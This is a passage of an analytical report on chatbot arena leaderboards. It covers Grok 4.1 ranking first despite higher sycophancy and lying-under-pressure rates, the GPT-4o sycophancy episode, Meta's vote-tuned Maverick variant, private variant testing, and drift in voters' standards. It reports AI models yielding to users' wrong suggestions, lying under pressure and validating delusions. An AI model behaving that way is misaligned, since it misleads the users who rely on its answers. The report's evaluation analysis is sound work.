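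Neither account mentions arena votes, which differ from thumbs-up ratings. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer from a product they chose and know by name, and rating is optional. An arena voter sees two answers side by side and may notice that one is gushing by comparing them, which a ChatGPT user can't do.

The episode is still relevant to arenas for two reasons. First, OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures in its small user tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use. It doesn't report how the update did on each measure, but if the side-by-side preferences also looked good, then a comparison much like an arena battle missed the problem. Second, the faults became clear over a weekend of wide use, while the typical arena vote comes after a single exchange. An arena would therefore be a poor place to discover that a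 chatbot becomes tiresome or harmful after a few days of use.

### Grok 4.1 at the top of the ranking

Seven months later, Grok 4.1 took first place on Chatbot Arena with worse sycophancy figures than its predecessor. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the version that reasons before answering led the text ranking on its release in November with 1,483 points. That was 31 points above the best model from any other company, enough to win about 54 of 100 votes against it. The version that answers immediately came second with 1,465. The earlier Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

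xAI was open about what it had worked on. It trained Grok 4.1 to improve its style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models scoring the answers. It also tested early builds on its own users, who preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy test in which a user asks a factual question and hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 gave in 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 gave in 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it didn't. The company writes that it trained the model to be less sycophantic and that this worked, but the finished model still adopted wrong suggestions about three times as often as Grok 4. Its rate of lying under pressure, on a separate test, rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without.

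The capability scores in the same document hardly changed. Grok 4.1 matched Grok 4 on a test of biology knowledge, scored a point higher on chemistry, and solved 39% of the hacking challenges, down from 43%. These figures look like what critics of arenas fear, a large rise in rank with more sycophancy and little new capability.

But xAI chose those capability tests to detect dangerous knowledge, and they are weak evidence of how well a model edits an essay or explains a tax form. xAI also reported that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model. Voters may have preferred better writing, fewer mistakes or a livelier personality, and the sycophancy may have been a side effect that won few votes. Grok 4.1 shows that a model can lead the ranking while being more sycophantic than its predecessor, but one case can't establish that sycophancy caused its high ranking.

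Grok 4.1's successor, Grok 4.20, makes that explanation less likely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives rates of 4% and 3% on the same kind of test, below even Grok 4's. In longer simulated conversations, Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions 2% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 4% for Grok 4. If voters had mainly been rewarding sycophancy, Grok 4.20 should have ranked lower than Grok 4.1. But three test versions of it ranked 4th, 7th and 9th on April 8, 2026, when Grok 4.1 was 12th, according to the list reproduced in a bank's summary, MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026).

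This second case is also hard to interpret because Grok 4.20 was newer and reasoned better, which may have outweighed any votes it lost by disagreeing with people. The ranked models were betas, while xAI tested the final version. Grok 4.20 also did no better than Grok 4 on another xAI test, which checks whether a model changes its answer to suit users with opposite beliefs. Even so, a model evidently doesn't need to be as sycophantic as Grok 4.1 to stay near the top.

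### Are rising scores a sign of persuasiveness?

One hypothesis is that arena scores have risen partly because training on human feedback has taught models to persuade, and that voters can't tell a persuasive answer from a correct one. The leading models of mid-2025 scored higher than an earlier linear trend predicted for their release dates. GPT-5 scored 1,430 or 1,442, depending on the version, when the trend predicted about 1,406. DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,418 instead of 1,375, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 instead of 1,384. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether models feed a user's delusions.

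The hypothesis is presented alongside alternatives, some of which explain the same facts more simply. The trend may have been wrong from the start, since it was based on few models and progress need not follow a straight line. Changes in the arena's methods may also explain the scores, since it switched to style control and began weighting battles differently between May and July 2025. A change in the scale's reference point would also raise every leading model's score at once, and all the leading models did score above the trend line.

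A shift of that kind can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was 71 points above the line and GPT-5 only 24 or 36. Persuasiveness might explain the difference, but so might ordinary scatter, and three models are too few to tell which.

Another rival explanation is that models began to reason before answering, which made them better and broke the old trend. xAI entered Grok 4.1 both with and without reasoning, which allows a rough check. The two versions were only 18 points apart, so reasoning before each answer doesn't account for a very large gain in that model. The comparison can't rule out that training a model to reason also improves the answers it gives without reasoning.

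There is little evidence for persuasion itself. Spiral-Bench measures something closer to sycophancy, which differs from persuasion because it leaves the user's opinion unchanged. xAI ran a persuasion test in which a model tries to get another chatbot to say a secret word. Grok 4 won 13% of these games and Grok 4.1 won none, although Grok 4.1 ranked far higher with voters. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because tricking a chatbot in a word game is very different from convincing a person that a faulty formula works.

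Despite its flaws, the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that persuasion could be raising scores, but the changes in method and the arrival of reasoning models are enough to explain why scores rose above the trend. A direct test would compare older and newer models in battles where the right answer is known. If persuasion is behind the rise, wrong answers from newer models should beat right ones more often than wrong answers from older models did.

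## Can a developer raise its score without making a better model?

In April 2025, a version of a Meta model that the company had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena, while the version it had released for anyone to download ranked 32nd. This remains the best-known example of a developer tuning a model for votes, and it drew attention to how the arena deals with the companies it ranks.

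### Two versions of Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 in the arena, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in the small print that Meta had optimised this version "for conversationality", and that it was not the version people could download, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told the site that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

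The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control, the model fell from second place to fifth. The operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten their rules, which Meta had not explicitly broken. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

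Later that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

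So a developer can move a model a long way up the ranking by tuning it, without building a new one. It is harder to say whether the tuned Maverick was also a better model. Its longer answers may have been more helpful as well as more pleasing, and people outside Meta couldn't download it to run the usual benchmarks. Zuckerberg also had a reason to play down the ranking, since the version Meta released ranked 35th when he spoke.

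Ranking 32nd also doesn't prove that the released version was poor. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. It did much worse on long documents. In a test of how well models follow a complicated story, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few arena voters would have noticed, because few of them submit text that long.

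### Testing 27 variants in private

The version of Maverick that voters liked was one of many. Three weeks after the release, a group led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena, published an audit of the site called *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They used records of 2 million battles and 243 models. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and looked for private variants, unreleased versions that a developer tests under a code name.

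"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that read images. The startup Reka had one, and no university laboratory had any. The researchers identified each variant's developer by asking the variant itself, so some attributions may be wrong, but the arena's operators did not dispute the count for Meta in their reply.

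When a test ended, the developer saw the variant's score but the public didn't. The developer could then release its favourite and drop the others. Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects both parts of that charge. It says LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Large companies submitted more, it says, because they build more. It also says LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

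Both sides have a point about whether the policy was unstated. LMArena had published rules for unreleased models, but they evidently didn't make explicit that developers may test several variants, since LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" this. The permission now appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

The charge of favouritism is harder to judge. Cohere's nine tests show that the site did not shut smaller companies out. However, Singh and colleagues say they did not know others were testing several variants until they contacted the operators about something else in November 2024. Four of Cohere's variants were also experiments for the audit. Counting variants doesn't show which developers knew they could ask to test several.

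### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer submits ten model variants that voters like equally. Their scores will still differ, because different voters judge each variant on different prompts. If the developer keeps only the variant with the highest score, luck will have raised that score.

The same thing happens with coins. If ten people each flip a fair coin 100 times, the best of them will get about 58 heads on average, although none of the coins favours heads. The standard deviation for 100 flips is 5 heads, and the expected best of ten results lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For arena scores, the calculation is:

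expected advantage from luck = (a factor that depends on the number of variants) × (standard deviation of the noise in one score)

The interval of ±22 points for a model with 1,000 decisive votes corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is about 6.3 points.

| Equal variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Points gained with 1,000 votes each | Points gained with 3,000 votes each |
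|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 17 points matters when 26 points separate first place from tenth, but it is much smaller than the audit's best-known figure. Singh and colleagues write in their summary that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. But the body of the paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants.

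LMArena objected that these numbers came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily rather than measured on the site. By LMArena's own analysis, the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, assuming that every vote has a winner. If a third of the votes are ties, which add less noise, the figure falls to just under 12.

The operators are right about luck, because ten equal variants could produce a 100-point gain by chance only if each score were based on about 30 votes, and the site required far more. A gain that large would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

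Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, and two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that a developer who sees both scores can publish the higher one.

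An advantage from luck shrinks as people keep voting. Suppose the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants enters the ranking with 17 lucky points from its first 1,000 votes. If the operators keep those votes and add 2,000 new ones, the expected advantage falls to less than 6 points, and after 9,000 new votes it is below 2.

### What fresh votes do not remove

Developers usually finish with several candidates that were trained slightly differently and are good at different things, so variants are rarely equal in practice. Singh and colleagues submitted two such candidates for a larger Aya Vision model. Both had done well on Cohere's internal tests, but one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models between them. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 70.

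Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. Noise raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to about 23 points, so the best of them should be about 35 points above the average. About 8 of those points are luck and will fade as more people vote. The other 27 will remain because voters really prefer that variant.

LMArena thinks a good benchmark should work this way. It argues that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model serves everyone. The argument is sound if voters prefer the variant because it is more often right or more useful. But LMArena has shown only that a lasting gain reflects a lasting preference, and the 27 points would last just as long if voters preferred the variant for its added headings and compliments.

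When a developer chooses among variants, the one that leads on the arena may be a little worse at mathematics or at following long instructions, so the developer has to weigh the lead against these weaknesses. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a famous ranking can decide the choice in that variant's favor. The developer then ends up with a model tuned for the arena without having trained on any votes.

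The published data can't settle this part of the dispute, which matters most for the ranking. Settling it would require the Arena scores of all 27 Meta variants and their results on tasks with checkable answers. If the variants that won votes also solved more tasks, LMArena's defence would hold in Meta's case.

### Who receives the prompts

A developer whose models appear in many battles also collects more user prompts. If it runs a model on its own servers, the site has to send each prompt there, so the developer can see all of them. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask the operators for a share, which under the policy at the time was up to 20% of the data on its own models.

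Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them, and another 41 models that the team classed as fully open source had received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding them brings the audit's total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena was right that 8.8% would be misleading as a figure for all open models. But the more important comparison still holds, since two companies received slightly more data than the developers of 124 open models combined.

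The imbalance had several causes, including how often each model was shown. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the battles in the sample, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users want to talk to good models. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the companies that are already ahead the most information about voters.

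Testing more private variants also increases a developer's share of the prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. It dropped about 88% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones, so the removals favored proprietary models less than the sampling did.

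More battles help a developer prepare, though they don't raise a model's score by themselves. In nearly 200,000 conversations that the site sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Most prompts are new, as the operators say, but a developer can still learn which subjects, languages and kinds of request are most common and choose its training material to match.

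### Training on arena data

To measure how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of an unfinished 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on example answers, giving each copy the same amount of training. The share of examples that came from arena battles was 0% for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers mathematics, code and other skills.

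The team tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that arena users had written. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Share of arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

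The win rate more than doubled, the 112% improvement that Singh and colleagues report. If human voters had given the same verdicts, this would have raised the model's Arena score by about 200 points. Its exam score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the arena, and they think large companies with more data could gain more.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard isn't Chatbot Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed list of questions, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the arena's. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained to imitate arena answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that language models can favor padded answers more than people do, so some of the gain might disappear with human voters. LMArena is right that the experiment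 doesn't establish a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena.

The prompts on ArenaHard are hard questions that real people asked, so a model that gets better at answering them may simply have become more useful to those people. This possibility is missing from the reply. MMLU is a poor check on it, because models answer MMLU with the letter of the right option rather than an explanation or a working program. The experiment would have been better evidence on whether arenas reward pleasing answers over capability if the team had counted how many of the answers were correct.

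I would still expect some advantage on the real site.

Training a model on the requests people make is an obvious way to improve its answers to them, and the developers with the most arena data have a strong incentive to use it. The size of the advantage is still unknown.

### The rules in 2026

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Under its April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can have an unreleased model on the leaderboard only if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one voters saw. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

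These rules should ensure that people can use the model that earned the score. They don't stop a developer from tuning for votes, as long as it releases the result. If Meta had released the chat version of Maverick, that version could have kept second place under these rules.

The rules on private testing have changed less. A developer may still test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and may withdraw one before it has enough votes. Arena reports the results privately and shares conversation data with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, though it now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

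To deal with lucky scores, Arena labels the score of a model it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena planned to apply the label only when a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The label now applies to every model tested anonymously before release, and the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but developers can still choose the variant that pleases voters most.

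The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer can use this prompt to make a model warmer or more talkative without retraining it. A later version of Arena's policy doesn't mention this option or repeat the statement that new and leading models may appear more often.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

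The audit appeared when Chatbot Arena had no commercial product. In September 2025 the company behind it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how the site's users respond to their models. Annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, reached $30 million in December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家.

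Some of Arena's customers are companies whose models it ranks. The January press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models, and says that Arena's revenue comes from AI labs and enterprises. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra, which analyses private companies, argues that if a company both pays Arena and competes on its leaderboard, people may suspect that money affects the ranking. Even the suspicion could ruin a business that depends on trust, though Sacra presents this as a risk and not as something that has happened.

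Arena responds that the payments keep the site running. In his June announcement, Angelopoulos thanked voters for helping to sustain "a free and independent platform". When the company raised money in October, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was starting to fill that role. It also says anyone can audit the leaderboard using its published policy and ranking code.

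The code guards against some kinds of favouritism, but without the full record of votes, outsiders can't check whether the operators treated every vote alike. An independent auditor with access to that record could check, and the company could easily pay for one from its revenue. Arena also has a strong reason not to sell places on the leaderboard, because a developer would gain little from a rank that everybody knew was for sale.

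A less dramatic conflict worries me more, because it needs no dishonesty.

Arena sells developers information about what its users like, and those same users then rank the developers' models. This is similar to an exam board selling lessons on its own exam. Even if the board marked every paper honestly, pupils whose schools had paid for the lessons would have an advantage. LMArena's defence of private testing applies here too, but its strength depends on how good the voters' judgment is.

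People can also try to distort a ranking by casting dishonest votes, and several research teams have shown that this is possible in principle.

### Tuning for voters and improving a product

Developers reasonably try to please their users, but Zuckerberg said in the interview with Patel that arena voters had turned out to be a poor guide to what those users want. He argued that arenas lean towards particular uses, which often differ from what ordinary people do with a product. When Meta optimised too much for arena rankings, it did not get the best product, the most use or the best feedback in its assistant, Meta AI. He said the company would instead judge its models by their value to Meta AI's users.

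He gave no figures, and a company's own users can mislead it too, as OpenAI found when people seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A thumbs-up and an arena vote both record first impressions. Someone who votes for a formula that fixes her order sheet hasn't yet sent the order. A week later she knows whether the total was right, and if it wasn't, she may well stop using the assistant that gave her the formula. The developer can learn this only from her later behaviour, if at all, and the arena never records it.

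In practice, the two kinds of tuning therefore differ in what improves besides the arena score. A developer could tune a copy of a model for votes, then give both versions to users at random for a month. If the tuned copy won more battles and its users also finished more of their work, made fewer corrections and kept coming back, the extra points would reflect a better product. If only its win rate rose, the developer would have raised the score without improving the product. Meta had both versions of Maverick and, by Zuckerberg's count, almost a billion monthly users of its assistant, but it has not published such a comparison.

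## Do voters judge by the same standard over time?

An unchanged model can still lose approval if users come to expect more. Users of nearly every popular chatbot have complained that it "got dumber". *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, raises the common suspicion that companies are quietly saving on computing power. The complaint is sometimes right, because companies do change their hosted models. But someone delighted with a chatbot in 2023 may find the same answers poor a year later, after seeing better ones elsewhere.

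The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated them in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Their result matters when voters' satisfaction is used as a sign of progress, because satisfaction will stay level if standards rise as fast as models improve.

### The same two models, month after month

Chen and colleagues kept 1,260,967 votes from a public record of about 1.8 million battles, using only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were frozen. They counted a model as frozen if its developer offered it as a dated snapshot, like OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or had published its weights. They left out 23 models whose names could refer to different versions from month to month. The remaining 106 models formed 2,231 pairs.

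Suppose two of these models meet in 100 battles in January and 100 in June, and voters reject both answers 15 times in January and 23 times in June. Neither model has changed, so the extra rejections must come from the people voting, the prompts they write, or the way the site runs the models and displays their answers. Voters can't be penalizing the models for being old, because they vote blind.

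A voter rejects both answers when neither meets her minimum standard. If that standard rises, she will reject both more often, but she may still prefer the same answer in each pair.

The researchers fitted a regression that compares each pair only with itself at other times. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.1), which is about a tenth of the mean share of 17.1%.

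A simpler count shows the same trend. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the overall share of these rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The pairs included some of the strongest models available in 2023 as well as small open models.

The speed of the rise is less certain than its direction. In month-by-month estimates, rejections of the same pair were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. The main estimate is probably higher because 92% of the votes date from 2024, when the rise was 1.91 points a month. Most pairs were also compared for only a few months, so the figure for the whole period joins many short comparisons end to end. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was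 1.10 points a month.

### Harsher verdicts, same preferences

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other. The share of these decisive votes fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. But people who still chose a winner chose as before. When two models' ratings were at least 20 points apart, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Over the 7.4 months of data from that year, it probably changed by no more than 1.9 percentage points in either direction, while the share of rejections rose by about 14 percentage points.

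Results were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and later recovered only part of the loss. There were few votes then, on a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable preferences comes mainly from 2024. The share is also pooled across model pairs, so it could hide pairs that moved in opposite directions.

Stable preferences preserve the order of the ranking, but rising rejections can still change the scores, because Chatbot Arena counts a vote against both answers as a tie. Suppose 64 of 100 battles have a winner and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Splitting the other 36 equally gives it almost 61 wins, a lead of about 75 points. If voters reject both answers in another 14 battles and the stronger model still wins two-thirds of the remaining 50, it has just over 58 wins and its lead shrinks to about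 58 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

If the operators left out ties and rejections, the lead in this example would be 120 points both times. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found another reason to consider leaving out ties. They tested four rating systems on three sets of arena votes, and the systems generally predicted the next vote slightly better when they ignored ties. How often voters called a tie had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were and more to do with the prompt. Ties were about 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy. A tie may therefore reflect the question more than how evenly matched the two models are.

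### Prompts, servers and the voting page

Freezing the models rules out new versions as an explanation, but not the others. Chen and colleagues tested the others by adjusting for recorded differences or repeating the analysis on a narrower set of votes. The table shows the main results, all statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Votes included, or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in points |
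|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

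Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise. People may have moved from asking chatbots for limericks to asking for business plans. The record doesn't include the prompts, but a language model had tagged each one for seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for expert knowledge. Adjusting for these tags barely changed the result, and the rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

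The tags are coarse, though. A tag can mark a spreadsheet question as problem-solving, but it can't show that people who used to ask about one formula now paste in the whole workbook. The researchers estimate that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the trend. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes a perfect description of the prompts could explain, and it drops to 2.7 if that share is assumed to be larger. The best check would use identical prompts. Among prompts flagged in the data as frequently repeated, rejections rose by 1.61 points a month, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 3.5.

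The site or its suppliers could also have changed how they ran a frozen model, for example by giving it new standing instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would usually alter how much the model writes. Only eight of the 40 models the team checked kept a stable answer length, and for pairs of these the rise was slower but still clear. The slower rise isn't necessarily due to how the site ran the models, since these pairs also come from different months than the other pairs and started with fewer rejections.

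Programmers edited the voting page 56 times during the period. The rise continued between edits, and the jumps at the eleven largest edits were no bigger than those on arbitrarily chosen dates. But the edit dates come from the code's public history, and an edit may have reached the site later.

On 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and rejections jumped by almost 9 points. A new top-rated ChatGPT model arrived at the same time. Standards that rise slowly with experience wouldn't produce such a sudden jump, so a change in who was voting or what they asked seems more likely. Leaving out the last week lowers the overall rise to 1.56 points a month, so the finding doesn't depend on that week.

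### The same voters and new voters

Ratings can fall when the group of voters changes, even if each person's standard stays the same. Early buyers of a product tend to like it more than later buyers do, and the first users of Chatbot Arena may have been enthusiasts who were easy to please.

To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among cases where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. That estimate is based on 11,642 votes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6.

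Newcomers became harsher too. Looking only at each voter's first recorded vote, the team found that people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to do so than newcomers in May 2023. If these really were first votes, practice on the site can't explain the change, so newcomers must have arrived with higher standards or harder questions.

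The weak point is that the record identifies voters by network address, which a whole office or university may share and an internet provider may change. Some "voters" are therefore several people, and some "newcomers" are old users with a new address. A change in who is voting from a shared address could look like one person growing stricter, and the effect of practice on the site could look like higher expectations brought from elsewhere when an old user is counted as new. Both mistakes would have to be common to produce all of these results, but they make the split between old and new voters less exact than it appears.

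### Higher expectations or sharper eyes?

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation from psychology called adaptation-level theory. People judge a thing against a reference point formed by everything similar they have experienced, so a chatbot that stays the same seems worse as other chatbots improve. Voters who had seen a strong model in one battle were no harsher in the next, which suggests that the reference point moves slowly.

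The votes fit this theory but can't confirm it, partly because the record doesn't show which other chatbots people had used. The average strength of the arena's models also rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes about as well. Voters may also have kept the same standard and become better at spotting mistakes, which would be good for an arena. The researchers call both changes becoming "pickier" because a rejection looks the same either way.

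In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied what people expected of a model. Each of 162 participants worked on three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models, after reading a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded. Participants' opinions of the model changed depending on whether it had met their expectations, but their performance on the tasks did not predict the change.

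This supports the idea that people judge the same model differently when they expect different things. But the effect on ratings was the opposite of the one in the arena. People who had read the flattering description lowered their initial opinion of the model, but still thought better of it afterwards than people who had read the unflattering one. This is likely because the description improved the model's reputation as well as raising expectations, whereas blind voters don't know which model they are judging. For the same reason, Morabito and colleagues probably go too far when they extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards.

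### Fewer rejections among the best models

Arena's own figures on rejections suggest the opposite. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) covers a conference talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, who tracked "both are bad" votes in battles among the top 25 models. Before reasoning models, voters rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of these battles. The share fell to about 12% after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest data.

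Gostev also looked at prompts that Arena classifies as expert work. Among these, the rejection rate for software fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, while the rates for medicine, finance and law fell only modestly. Across all prompts, the rejection rate for mathematics started at around 25–27% and fell a great deal, and the rate for creative writing fell less.

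These figures don't contradict the rising standards, because Gostev's top 25 changes whenever a better model replaces an older one. His figure combines two changes:

change in rejections = increase from stricter voters − decrease from better answers

Chen and colleagues removed the second term by holding the models fixed, but their data also show how the two terms can cancel out. Across all battles, frozen or not, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period the models improved enough that an average one from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the start. Rejections rose by 17.8 points for the same pair of models but by only 1.2 points overall, so better answers must have offset roughly 17 points. If the arena had still been using its May 2023 models in August 2024, voters would have rejected both answers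 in about 37% of battles, by this rough estimate.

The frozen-pair data also stop a month before OpenAI released o1, and Gostev's figures show the large drop only after that. Since then, either the models have improved faster than voters' standards have risen, or the standards have stopped rising. Without frozen-pair results from 2025 and 2026, we can't tell which.

The decline Gostev reports is good evidence that the best models now meet more of the requests people bring to the site. It probably understates the improvement, since he notes that users' prompts and expectations have changed a lot and that people now ask harder questions. For the same reason, he doesn't read a later rise in rejections of expert quantitative answers as a sign that the models got worse. The top-25 limit also became more selective as the list of models grew. Only 17 models took part in blind battles in May 2023,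 so the limit would have excluded none of them. But this can't explain a drop after o1, when the list was already long.

Satisfaction is still different from capability. The user with the broken order sheet won't press "both are bad" if both formulas produce a neat total that is too low. Some of the fall to 9% could come from more convincing or pleasant answers. The steep improvement in mathematics suggests that capability accounts for a good part of the fall, because models have also improved greatly on problems with checkable answers there.

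### Re-anchoring verdicts on frozen models

To compare satisfaction between years, an arena has to know how far the standard has moved. Chen and colleagues propose measuring this on frozen models and subtracting it, which they call re-anchoring:

adjusted rejections = observed rejections − rise on the frozen pairs since the starting month

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of battles between frozen models in January and 21% in June. They reject both answers in 12% of battles involving a model released in June. Subtracting the 6-point rise gives 6%, an estimate of how often January's voters would have rejected both answers in that model's battles.

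The researchers tested the method on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model, they measured the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. An unchanged model should then show no trend. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

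The correction therefore removed most of the drift from votes that had not been used to measure it. This is strong evidence that the drift was common to all the models, because changes to particular models would have remained after the subtraction. It is weaker evidence that voters caused the drift, because harder prompts or a new page layout would also affect every pair, and the method would remove those effects just as well. Removing them helps an operator who only wants comparable figures.

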